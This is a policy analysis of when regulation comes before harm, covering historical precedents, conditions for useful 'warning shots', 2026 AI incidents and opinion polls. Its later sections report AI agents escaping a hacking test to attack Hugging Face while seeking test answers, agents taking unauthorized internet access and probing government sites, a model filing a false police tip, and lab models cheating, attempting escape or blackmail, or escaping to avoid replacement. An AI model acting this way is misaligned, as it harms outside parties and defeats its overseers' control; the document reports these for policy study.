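In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the ban as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The committee then held four meetings of experts on how lasers damage eyes and how sudden blindness affects people. Opponents of a ban replied that it was better to be blinded than killed.

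By 1995 blinding laser weapons existed. The Chinese company Norinco was advertising a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind someone a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign for a ban, because governments could no longer treat the problem as distant. The United States, the only country that had openly opposed a ban in January, changed its position in September after a report by Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress. Governments adopted the ban six weeks later.

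The ban on blinding laser weapons came early, after they could be built but before they spread. However, Inter Press Service mentioned unconfirmed reports of laser weapons in the Iran-Iraq war, and Britain had put dazzling lasers on warships in the early 1980s. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) states, more carefully than some accounts, that the ban preceded wide deployment.

The treaty requires little of governments. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind, but armies may keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons. Ten countries wanted to ban production as well, and four objected that this would require inspections. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the treaty has no inspections or sanctions and doesn't prevent stockpiling. Yet the US Army cancelled its rifle laser before the vote, and by 1996 Norinco seemed to have withdrawn its product.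 The ban took effect in 1998, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2014), which has used it as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons.

Governments had called the 1995 conference to tighten the rules on landmines, which were already maiming people and got far more public attention than lasers. But the Stockholm research institute SIPRI records that the delegates finished only the laser treaty, and the talks on mines continued into the following spring. In three weeks, the governments were able to agree on rules for a weapon that hardly any army had, but not for one that many armies relied on. This comes close to a historical test of Collingridge's point that control gets harder once people depend on a technology.

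### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. For ten years the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

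The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, argues that the ozone hole had this effect only because many other conditions were in place. The UN Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for CFCs, so it went from opposing a phase-out to supporting one. That made it easier for the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, to back a strong treaty.

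The treaty began with modest limits and tightened them over time, and it combined trade sanctions with money for poorer countries. Countries have since phased out 98% of the chemicals relative to 1990 levels. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a UN estimate that this will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

Governments tightened the ozone treaty as evidence of harm grew. NIH also loosened its gene-splicing guidelines as it became clearer that the research was safe, though more slowly than many scientists wanted. Neither case supports Dean Ball's worry that legislators get stuck with their first attempt.

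### Two American drug laws

By the 1930s almost everyone agreed that the US drug law of 1906 was obsolete. It allowed the sale of a useless diabetes cure and a tonic containing radium. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) displayed such products in an exhibition that a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". But a bill to replace the law spent five years in Congress. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that legislators had settled most of the arguments by 1937 and still hadn't acted.

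That year a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug without testing the solvent, a poison related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. *Part II* of the FDA's official history credits the outcry with pushing the bill through and reshaping its section on drugs. From 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Another version of the FDA history notes that this was neither the first nor the last public health bill that Congress passed only after a medicine had killed people.

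The 1938 act was a reaction to one disaster, but it was in place before the next. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors recommended for morning sickness, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. In the United States, the 1938 act allowed an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, to refuse to approve the drug because the company's evidence of safety was too weak. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links only 17 American cases to the drug. This is the best historical support for the hope that a warning shot from AI will lead to a law in time to prevent something worse.

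Those 17 births happened because the act barely covered drug trials. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that while the application was pending, the company gave over 2.5 million tablets to some 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about high prices and misleading advertising, and his bill was losing support when he told the press about thalidomide in July 1962. Congress unanimously passed a revised bill in October.

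The new law regulated trials and ended a rule that let companies sell a drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. But approvals of new drugs fell from about 46 a year to about 16 in the following decade, and critics blamed the law for higher prices and lost treatments. Some of the missing drugs presumably didn't work, but the totals don't show how many.

### Warning shots and international agreements

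The Option Space also asked a more general question, when warning shots lead to agreements between countries. Its review looked at nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and pandemics. The cases had to be well documented and distinct, and to come up often in discussions of AI governance. They also had to differ in how much cooperation followed. The review found that agreements were more likely under five conditions:

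- People could tell clearly what had caused the harm.
- The harm crossed borders.
- The main countries' interests pointed the same way.
- Somebody had a workable solution ready.
- A trusted institution already existed that could bring governments together.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes, and the US government overhauled its safety rules. Other countries sent observers and revised their training, but they signed no treaty, because the accident had harmed nobody abroad and Americans could fix the faults themselves.

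The Chernobyl accident in 1986 spread fallout across Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, drafted through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the Soviet Union already belonged to. They oblige countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents and set out how to help one another afterwards, but they don't make reactors safer, which is the harder part of the problem.

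After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and it became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl.

COVID-19 met fewer of the conditions. It did harm worldwide, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, but governments quarrelled over whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory, and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens. Smaller outbreaks had already served as warnings. SARS in 2003 led to stronger reporting rules, while Ebola in 2014 led mainly to calls for better preparation. COVID-19 killed millions, but the agreement that followed was limited. The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is legally binding, but the WHO can't enforce it directly, the United States isn't part of it, and the negotiators left open how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens.

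The newsletter describes its findings as a rough map rather than a predictive model, but even that may overstate their value, because five conditions drawn from a handful of cases will always fit those cases well. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA already existed, yet the accident led only to a non-binding action plan. The review also sets aside the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, which governments agreed before any major disaster, so it can't show whether warning shots work better than acting early.

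### Proposals written in advance

A legislature under pressure to act within days or weeks tends to adopt a proposal that somebody has already written. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, gives the American bank rescue of 2008 as an example. Congress passed it within days, largely on terms from a three-page proposal that, by this account, the Treasury had drafted months before the crash.

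In 2020 it emerged that hackers had broken into many organisations, including US government agencies, through software made by SolarWinds. Nine months earlier, an official commission on cyber policy had published more than 80 recommendations. Congress drew heavily on them in 2022 when it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to the government. Officials and legislators carried out about 80% of the recommendations within five years.

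A proposal that is ready when a crisis comes may not be a good answer to it. Gabsherm's third example is the PATRIOT Act, built from surveillance plans that lacked enough political support until the attacks of 11 September 2001. A milder example is the drug law of 1962, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide was an effective sedative.

All three of gabsherm's examples ended in a law, which makes preparation look more powerful than it is. After school shootings, gun-control bills are often ready and still fail. The three proposals also came from inside government, so they are weak evidence of what outside campaigners can achieve with their own draft. They do support Leicht's advice to focus early on expert bodies, since a commission or a treasury can have both a plan and the standing to get it read.

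If the sponsors of the imaginary Model Containment Act lost the first vote, they could keep the text up to date and bring it back after an AI incident.

### How often early action was needless

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner checked this claim against 88 health and environmental cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least 67% confidence that the risk wasn't there.

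Only four of the 88 cases passed. About a third turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain, and scientists hadn't settled the question for another third. In most of the others, either no government had regulated or the critics had looked at only part of the risk.

The four false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, extra planting against a maize disease, and the American swine flu programme of 1976. The flu programme began when twelve soldiers fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths.

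One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which was in effect a conditional rule. The head of the Center for Disease Control and some colleagues reportedly rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. Waiting would have been right in 1976, but their concern had some basis, since in 1957 flu had spread widely when only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had been given.

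The 88 cases are ones that critics complained about, not a sample of all early rules, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which early rules prove needless. The figure also counts undecided cases in the regulators' favour. Without them, there are about 29 real dangers for every four false alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, a practice that could explain why it found so few false alarms. Oddly, the four don't include the gene-splicing guidelines, which seem to fit the definition because NIH acted on a suspected danger that scientists now think didn't exist.

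A different count gives a much higher figure. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who followed up 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971. With decades of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. He counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them, and he didn't start from a list of complaints. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised institution rather than from officials or campaigners, and when the news wasn't already full of other scares. How much publicity a warning got made no difference to whether it was right. According to the publisher's description of the book, a false alarm also damages regulators' credibility, which is Leicht's fear about AI.

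Even by Mazur's count, more than half of the warnings were sound. In the earlier worked example, acting early could be the better choice when the danger had only a 5% chance of being real. But most of the warnings concerned chemicals, foods and medicines, for which scientists had animal tests or records of sick people, so the share that proved sound can't be used to estimate the chance that AI will escape human control.

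### Cases nobody collects

Early regulation has probably been more common than the histories suggest. An editor and advisers chose the European Environment Agency's cases, and most of them are about governments that ignored a warning. People write books about lead in petrol because it harmed so many children. If an early rule prevented a harm of that size, there may be no book about it, because there was no harm to investigate.

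The famous examples of early regulation make it look easier than it is. In 1975 there was hardly any biotechnology industry to object to the gene-splicing guidelines, and when governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, only a few small programmes depended on them. CFCs were a big business, and governments agreed on a treaty only after scientists had found the ozone hole and companies had a profitable substitute. None of these cases shows a government imposing a costly early rule on a large industry that was still fighting it.

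### Where AI fits

The debate about losing control of AI resembles the 1975 debate about gene splicing in some ways. Specialists raised the alarm themselves, they disagree about whether the danger is real, and they have little direct evidence. But the politics are much less favourable to regulation. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, thinks the conference succeeded partly because scientists settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form, and doubts that the approach would work where economic self-interest is strong. AI companies have enormous sums at stake, and opponents of regulation are already organised. Every biologist observed the 1974 moratorium, but no leading AI laboratory paused when campaigners asked for a pause in 2023.

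Governments also lack the funding leverage over AI developers that NIH had over biologists, because private investors pay for most frontier models. That leverage has weakened in biology too, as industry's spending on health research in the United States overtook the federal government's between 1986 and 1995. A rule on AI and biological weapons could still use public funding as leverage, by requiring laboratories that receive it to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders.

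AI cyberattacks look more like blinding lasers did in 1995, because the capability already exists. The laser treaty worked by separating weapons designed to blind from lasers with other uses. That line is much harder to draw with AI, because a model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who need to fix it. The reporting law that followed SolarWinds is a more promising precedent, because it avoids this problem by regulating what happens after an attack.

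International agreement on AI meets few of the five conditions. The Option Space points out that after an AI failure, people might dispute whether the model, its operator or an attacker was to blame, as they still do over the origin of COVID-19. No AI organization combines technical skill and diplomatic standing as the IAEA does. No company has a safer, equally profitable substitute for frontier models like the one DuPont had for CFCs, although a developer with better safeguards than its rivals might gain from a law that required them.

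Mandatory tests before a model's release would most closely resemble the two American drug laws, which Congress passed after people had been hurt. The early AI laws in California and New York require less, because a company doesn't have to convince a regulator that its model is safe before releasing it. Drug companies have had to do this for new drugs since 1938.

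## Whether AI incidents can prompt regulation before a catastrophe

Many people hope that a lesser AI accident will frighten legislators into acting before a much worse one, much as a poisonous medicine led to the US drug law of 1938. After an accident, campaigners can ask legislators to respond to a failure that everyone has seen, instead of asking them to impose costs because of a forecast.

AI incidents can prompt regulation in time only if a visible failure comes before a catastrophe. Early writers on AI risk often assumed that none would, because they expected a dangerous system to behave well until it was strong enough to win. That now looks less certain. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might hack well but plan badly and get caught. Developers also replace their models often, and a model that expected to be replaced might make a clumsy attempt to escape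 instead of waiting.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much more doubtful that incidents will prompt regulation. Models had already cheated on tests and, in artificial laboratory settings, tried to escape or blackmail their operators, and most people were unconcerned. Each sign was easy to dismiss because the model behaved that way rarely or seemed to be playing a role. The supplement predicts that people will see slightly more competent attempts as nothing new.

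The supplement also argues that people could not recover from the failure of a superintelligent system, so any disaster we survive will come from a weaker system and may lead people to the wrong remedy. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, AI companies could say that the real danger was terrorists, and that the world urgently needed better AI to fight pandemics. The supplement does allow that a minor disaster could lead to a sweeping ban if officials who already wanted one were ready to use the disaster to get it. It cites as a precedent the American invasion of Iraq, which followed attacks that Iraq had not carried out.

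### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, advocates of an immediate halt to frontier development turned doubts like these into a checklist. They argue that a warning shot will lead to effective action only if it meets eight conditions:

1. It is likely, given what AI can do.
2. It is timely, leaving enough time to prevent the larger danger.
3. It is visceral, meaning that it makes a strong impression.
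4. It is sudden enough for people to experience it as a single moment.
5. It is unexpected, so people have to rethink what they believed.
6. People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
7. It causes a backlash against AI development, not enthusiasm for more of it.
8. A workable policy response is available, with advocates in a position to promote it.

The Option Space also included a clear cause and a ready solution among its conditions for international agreements. This list adds surprise and the direction of the public's reaction.

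A warning has to meet all eight conditions, so small doubts about each one add up. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. In the earlier worked example, where an act works equally well early or late, waiting was the better policy only when the chance of a timely warning was above about 61%.

That calculation is too pessimistic in one way, since the conditions tend to hold or fail together. A visceral event, for example, is usually also sudden. There may also be many incidents. If each had a one-in-six chance of prompting a law, five independent incidents would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one. But they wouldn't be fully independent, because people who had lived through four incidents would be less surprised by a fifth.

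### A worked case: an attack on critical infrastructure

If hackers used AI agents to shut off an American city's water for a week, a law passed afterwards would count as early only if the catastrophe to be prevented were something worse, such as a loss of control over AI.

An AI-assisted attack on utilities is plausible, and it could come before a catastrophe, since AI systems aren't yet capable enough to escape human control for good. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, before capable AI agents existed. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) says AI is now making such attacks easier for state-backed hackers, and cites a report in The Telegraph of a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. The Center for AI Safety notes that even models behind the frontier raise the threat, because they let human hackers attack more often. However, defenders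 with early access to strong models may find the flaws first.

A visceral incident, such as a week without water, would make an impression. When criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021, they never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and Americans queued for petrol and panic-bought it. The cyberattack that caused the Ukrainian blackout took more technical skill, but the blackout lasted only hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The advocates conclude that disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication.

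The conditions that an event be **sudden and unexpected** are harder to meet. A single attack is sudden, but after two years of smaller ones, people might see it as a continuation of them. Experts have predicted attacks like this for decades, and films have depicted them. To surprise people, an attack would have to be unusually severe, or AI would have to play an unexpectedly large part.

It can be hard to establish whether AI was involved in an incident. Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by how fast it works, and a developer may discover the attackers among its own users, as Anthropic did in 2025. But when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, the role of AI was still unconfirmed weeks later.

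The case is weakest on whether an attack would cause a backlash against AI development. Utilities would want AI themselves, to find their flaws before attackers did. If a hostile state was responsible, the public would be angry with that state. The advocates think people would turn against AI development only if the disruption continued until they stopped believing AI could defend them.

The advocates don't grade whether a response is available, because that depends more on preparation than on the event. Legislators would probably find it easier to pass security standards for utilities, or requirements to report attacks, than limits on AI developers.

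The attack might therefore lead to a law that regulates water companies rather than AI. The advocates think it quite plausible that no warning shot will bring an appropriate response, and they advise governments not to wait for such an event. They set a high standard, because they want a halt to frontier development. A law requiring tests of frontier models would need a much smaller backlash, because a legislator can support tests and still want AI for defence.

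### Pandemics and military uses

A pandemic started with AI's help would shock the world, but AI's role would be hard to prove. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and here they would also have to show that the culprit had relied on a model. The model's developer might not have kept the records, or might prefer to hide them. A severe pandemic could leave governments little time for AI policy while companies kept developing AI. The advocates also expect little backlash, because doctors would be using AI to look for treatments.

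Military uses of AI are no more likely to prompt regulation. Armed forces have introduced AI for choosing targets gradually and partly in secret, so the public has no single event to react to. Commanders who see the advantages want more of it, and officials alarmed by a rival's superior drones would be more likely to fund their own than to seek limits. Pictures of armed robots confronting a crowd in a rich democracy would be more shocking, but people might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer and overlook the companies that develop the underlying AI.

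### Whether concern can grow without a disaster

According to a more hopeful theory, also from 2026, regulation doesn't require a disaster. Concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years without one, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses could create the political will to restrain AI even if no system ever escaped control. Most people are inattentive rather than indifferent, and the public often gets worked up about problems that are trivial or don't exist, so a minor incident or an open letter may be enough to get their attention.

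The theory also relies on the argument that politicians would act in time because they could be among the victims, and that they would treat the danger like a possible war with a rival power. The best comparison for this argument is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had exploded one.

The nuclear example also supports the opposite conclusion. Governments that understood the atomic bomb in advance responded by building it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, then spent decades enlarging their arsenals. A president who believes AI could be deadly may decide it is safest to have the most powerful AI.

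Critics of the theory also doubt that reasoning will convince people of the danger. They argue that such beliefs are largely emotional, so people change them after a visceral experience and learn little from history, and even less from abstract predictions. The experience may not have to be real, however. One critic suggests making the danger vivid through detailed scenarios, films or even a video game.

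Others worry that an AI incident could instead convince people that their country needs more capable AI for its defence. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans took a known rival seriously, but they responded by spending far more on science and speeding up their own technological development. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about whether people more often respond by supporting regulation or faster development.

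### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when thousands of its agents escaped the test environment. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing its source. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

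The attack met several of the eight conditions. It was sudden, it surprised many people, and nobody disputed AI's role once OpenAI had confirmed it. It was less visceral than a water shortage because it hardly affected anyone's daily life. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls for curbs on AI within days. But OpenAI argued that capable models should help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, and Hugging Face's chief executive called for "broad access to AI for every defender".

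OpenAI acted before Congress did. It paused some training for about two weeks from late July and announced the pause in August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The clearest political response came on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. The same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

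Both senators cited the attack, but the attack alone did not prompt Hawley's investigation. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he was responding to findings from OpenAI's own investigation, published in late August, and that he complained about how much the company had redacted. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for reporting duties, because a company's detailed account of an incident gives legislators something to question it about.

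The attack also influenced people already involved in AI policy. Amodei cited it as one reason he wanted slower progress, and the sponsors of three state laws called recent incidents a warning shot. It is less clear whether the attack influenced OpenAI. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, argued for mandatory federal rules and a duty to tell organisations promptly when a company's models break into their systems. That duty closely fits the July incident, but the essay doesn't mention Hugging Face. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had not previously supported, and attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities.

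*Will there be warning shots?* underestimated how much attention an AI incident would get, since an escape by AI agents became a major news story. Its doubts about the policy response have proved more accurate. An investigation puts an issue on the agenda, which is only the first of the four tests of political feasibility.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two days before Hawley's letter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He warned that they were racing to build AI that improves itself. No AI incident had just occurred, but his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

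Earlier resignations had attracted far less notice. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post with a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and with one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's roughly 1 million in its first two days. All three had worked at leading AI companies and gave similar warnings, but only Coxon's came after the summer's incidents. The comparison is some of the better evidence that an incident can make people more willing to listen.

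These are still only three cases, and they differed in other ways. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's warning, which made it harder to dismiss, and what spreads on social media depends a lot on luck.

Hawley's letter cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, said such warnings bolstered the investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and announced a bill to ban superintelligence, but he had already called for regulation, so the resignation may have affected his timing more than his position. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also credits the resignation with bringing senators together on a safety-testing bill.

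One weakness of Coxon's warning was its generality. A critical article in Fortune (2026) noted that he proposed no legislation and gave no examples of negligence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz predicted that such vagueness would increase public anxiety and lead to "terrible policy". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that other critics suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite rules that would favour them.

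The attack on Hugging Face gave Hawley something the resignation had not, a particular event at a particular company to ask about. He could quote the researchers to explain why the subject mattered, then turn to the attack. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* reported that Coxon was optimistic the attack would make AI companies more willing to agree on a slower pace. The warning and the incident were probably more effective together than alone.

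### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent gained internet access it was not supposed to have and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI reported the incident itself and again paused training of its most capable models. Kahn points out that the company had announced better security only a month earlier.

OpenAI had also been reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator, Transluce, found signs of a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents were responsible, and the department said it had found no evidence of impact.

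Even after incidents on the government's own websites, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and gave its lead over China as the reason. Condon describes him as believing that fears about AI are overblown. Earlier that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to share information about AI dangers. The July attack may have contributed to that agreement, but OpenAI's pause can't have, because the company had not yet announced it.

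By mid-October, six AI companies had also signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The order of events suggests that incidents helped prompt these steps, but so much happened in September that the steps can't be attributed to any single incident.

### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

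In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covered the complaint that followed. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A complaint from a city's police is a much smaller response than a Senate investigation. People may have been getting used to such incidents, as the supplement had predicted, but this one was also much less serious. In late September, Sam Altman still described the Hugging Face attack as the most severe event OpenAI had seen. To tell whether people were getting used to incidents or reacting in proportion to their severity, we would need a later incident as serious as the July attack that drew less attention.

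### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI's own tests revealed the weaknesses that the companies announced on 5 December, before anyone is known to have been harmed by them. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery.

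Most of this response was defensive, as the halt advocates would expect, but officials also wanted some restraint. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes a request to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, but they did restrict access to the findings.

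It is too early to look for new laws. Still, officials responded before the public had heard of the danger, which few people could see or understand. They already had a remedy, because governments had prepared the new standards against a different threat, future quantum computers. The NSA could also issue advice without a vote in Congress. Having a response ready seems to have mattered more than a visceral shock. Loss of control is a harder case, because experts have not agreed on a fix that an agency could tell everyone to install.

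## Opinion surveys on regulating AI

By the autumn of 2026, after months of AI agent escapes and public warnings, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that they wanted more AI regulation. But the prospects for early rules also depend on whether voters want governments to act before harm occurs, and whether they care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote.

### Support for regulation in general

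AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

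Someone can want AI under human control and expect the companies to ensure it, so these answers don't quite show support for a law. Other pollsters asked about regulation directly. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports on an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new rules and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 68% wanted regulation to ensure public safety and 61% wanted it to ensure economic stability.

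The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% chose "too little" and 8% "too much". By the summer, the "too little" share was 68%, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, it was 76% in a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, according to Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). Opinion probably moved, but some of the increase may come from the universities' use of different panels.

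None of these questions distinguishes support for regulating AI before it causes harm from support for regulating it afterwards. A respondent who wants more regulation may be thinking of current problems, such as fake videos, data centres or a chatbot that gave a teenager bad advice.

Koonin's claim that Americans object to AI's uses and energy consumption, but hardly at all to building more capable models, looks too strong. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and offered four options for the pace of development. Of those surveyed, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. However, more respondents worried about misuse than about loss of control, with 52% more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and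 33% about autonomous agents doing so.

### Support for acting before harm

Fewer polls ask about rules that would apply before anything has gone wrong. Of these rules, safety standards and tests have the most support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of those voters, 71% supported mandatory safety tests before a model's release, and 13% opposed them. AI can already carry out cyberattacks, but such tests could still catch a more dangerous model before the public gets it.

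Pauses also win majority support when people are simply asked whether they are for or against one. In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour. That October, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, found in a survey that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe.

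In September, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported almost the same level of support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill combines an AI pause with a ban on superintelligence, so we can't tell from the 68% which part people liked. A month later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

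Support for stopping AI development looks much weaker when people can choose something milder. Only 30% chose stopping in the Quinnipiac poll, where slowing down was an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded, from a different September poll, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

| Poll | Measure | In favour | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% opposed |
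| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% opposed |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% | 16% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | 47% preferred to slow down |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% preferred no regulation |
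| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% preferred standards |

### A worked example of wording effects

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The 78% came from a question that offered two policies. One required companies to build in safeguards, including some against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. The other left AI unregulated and made users solely responsible for illegal activity. Only 8% chose the second policy, so the result mainly shows that few people want no rules at all.

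Support was lower when the alternative was less extreme. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support was lowest, at 59%, when the question asked only whether people supported national-security testing of the most capable models.

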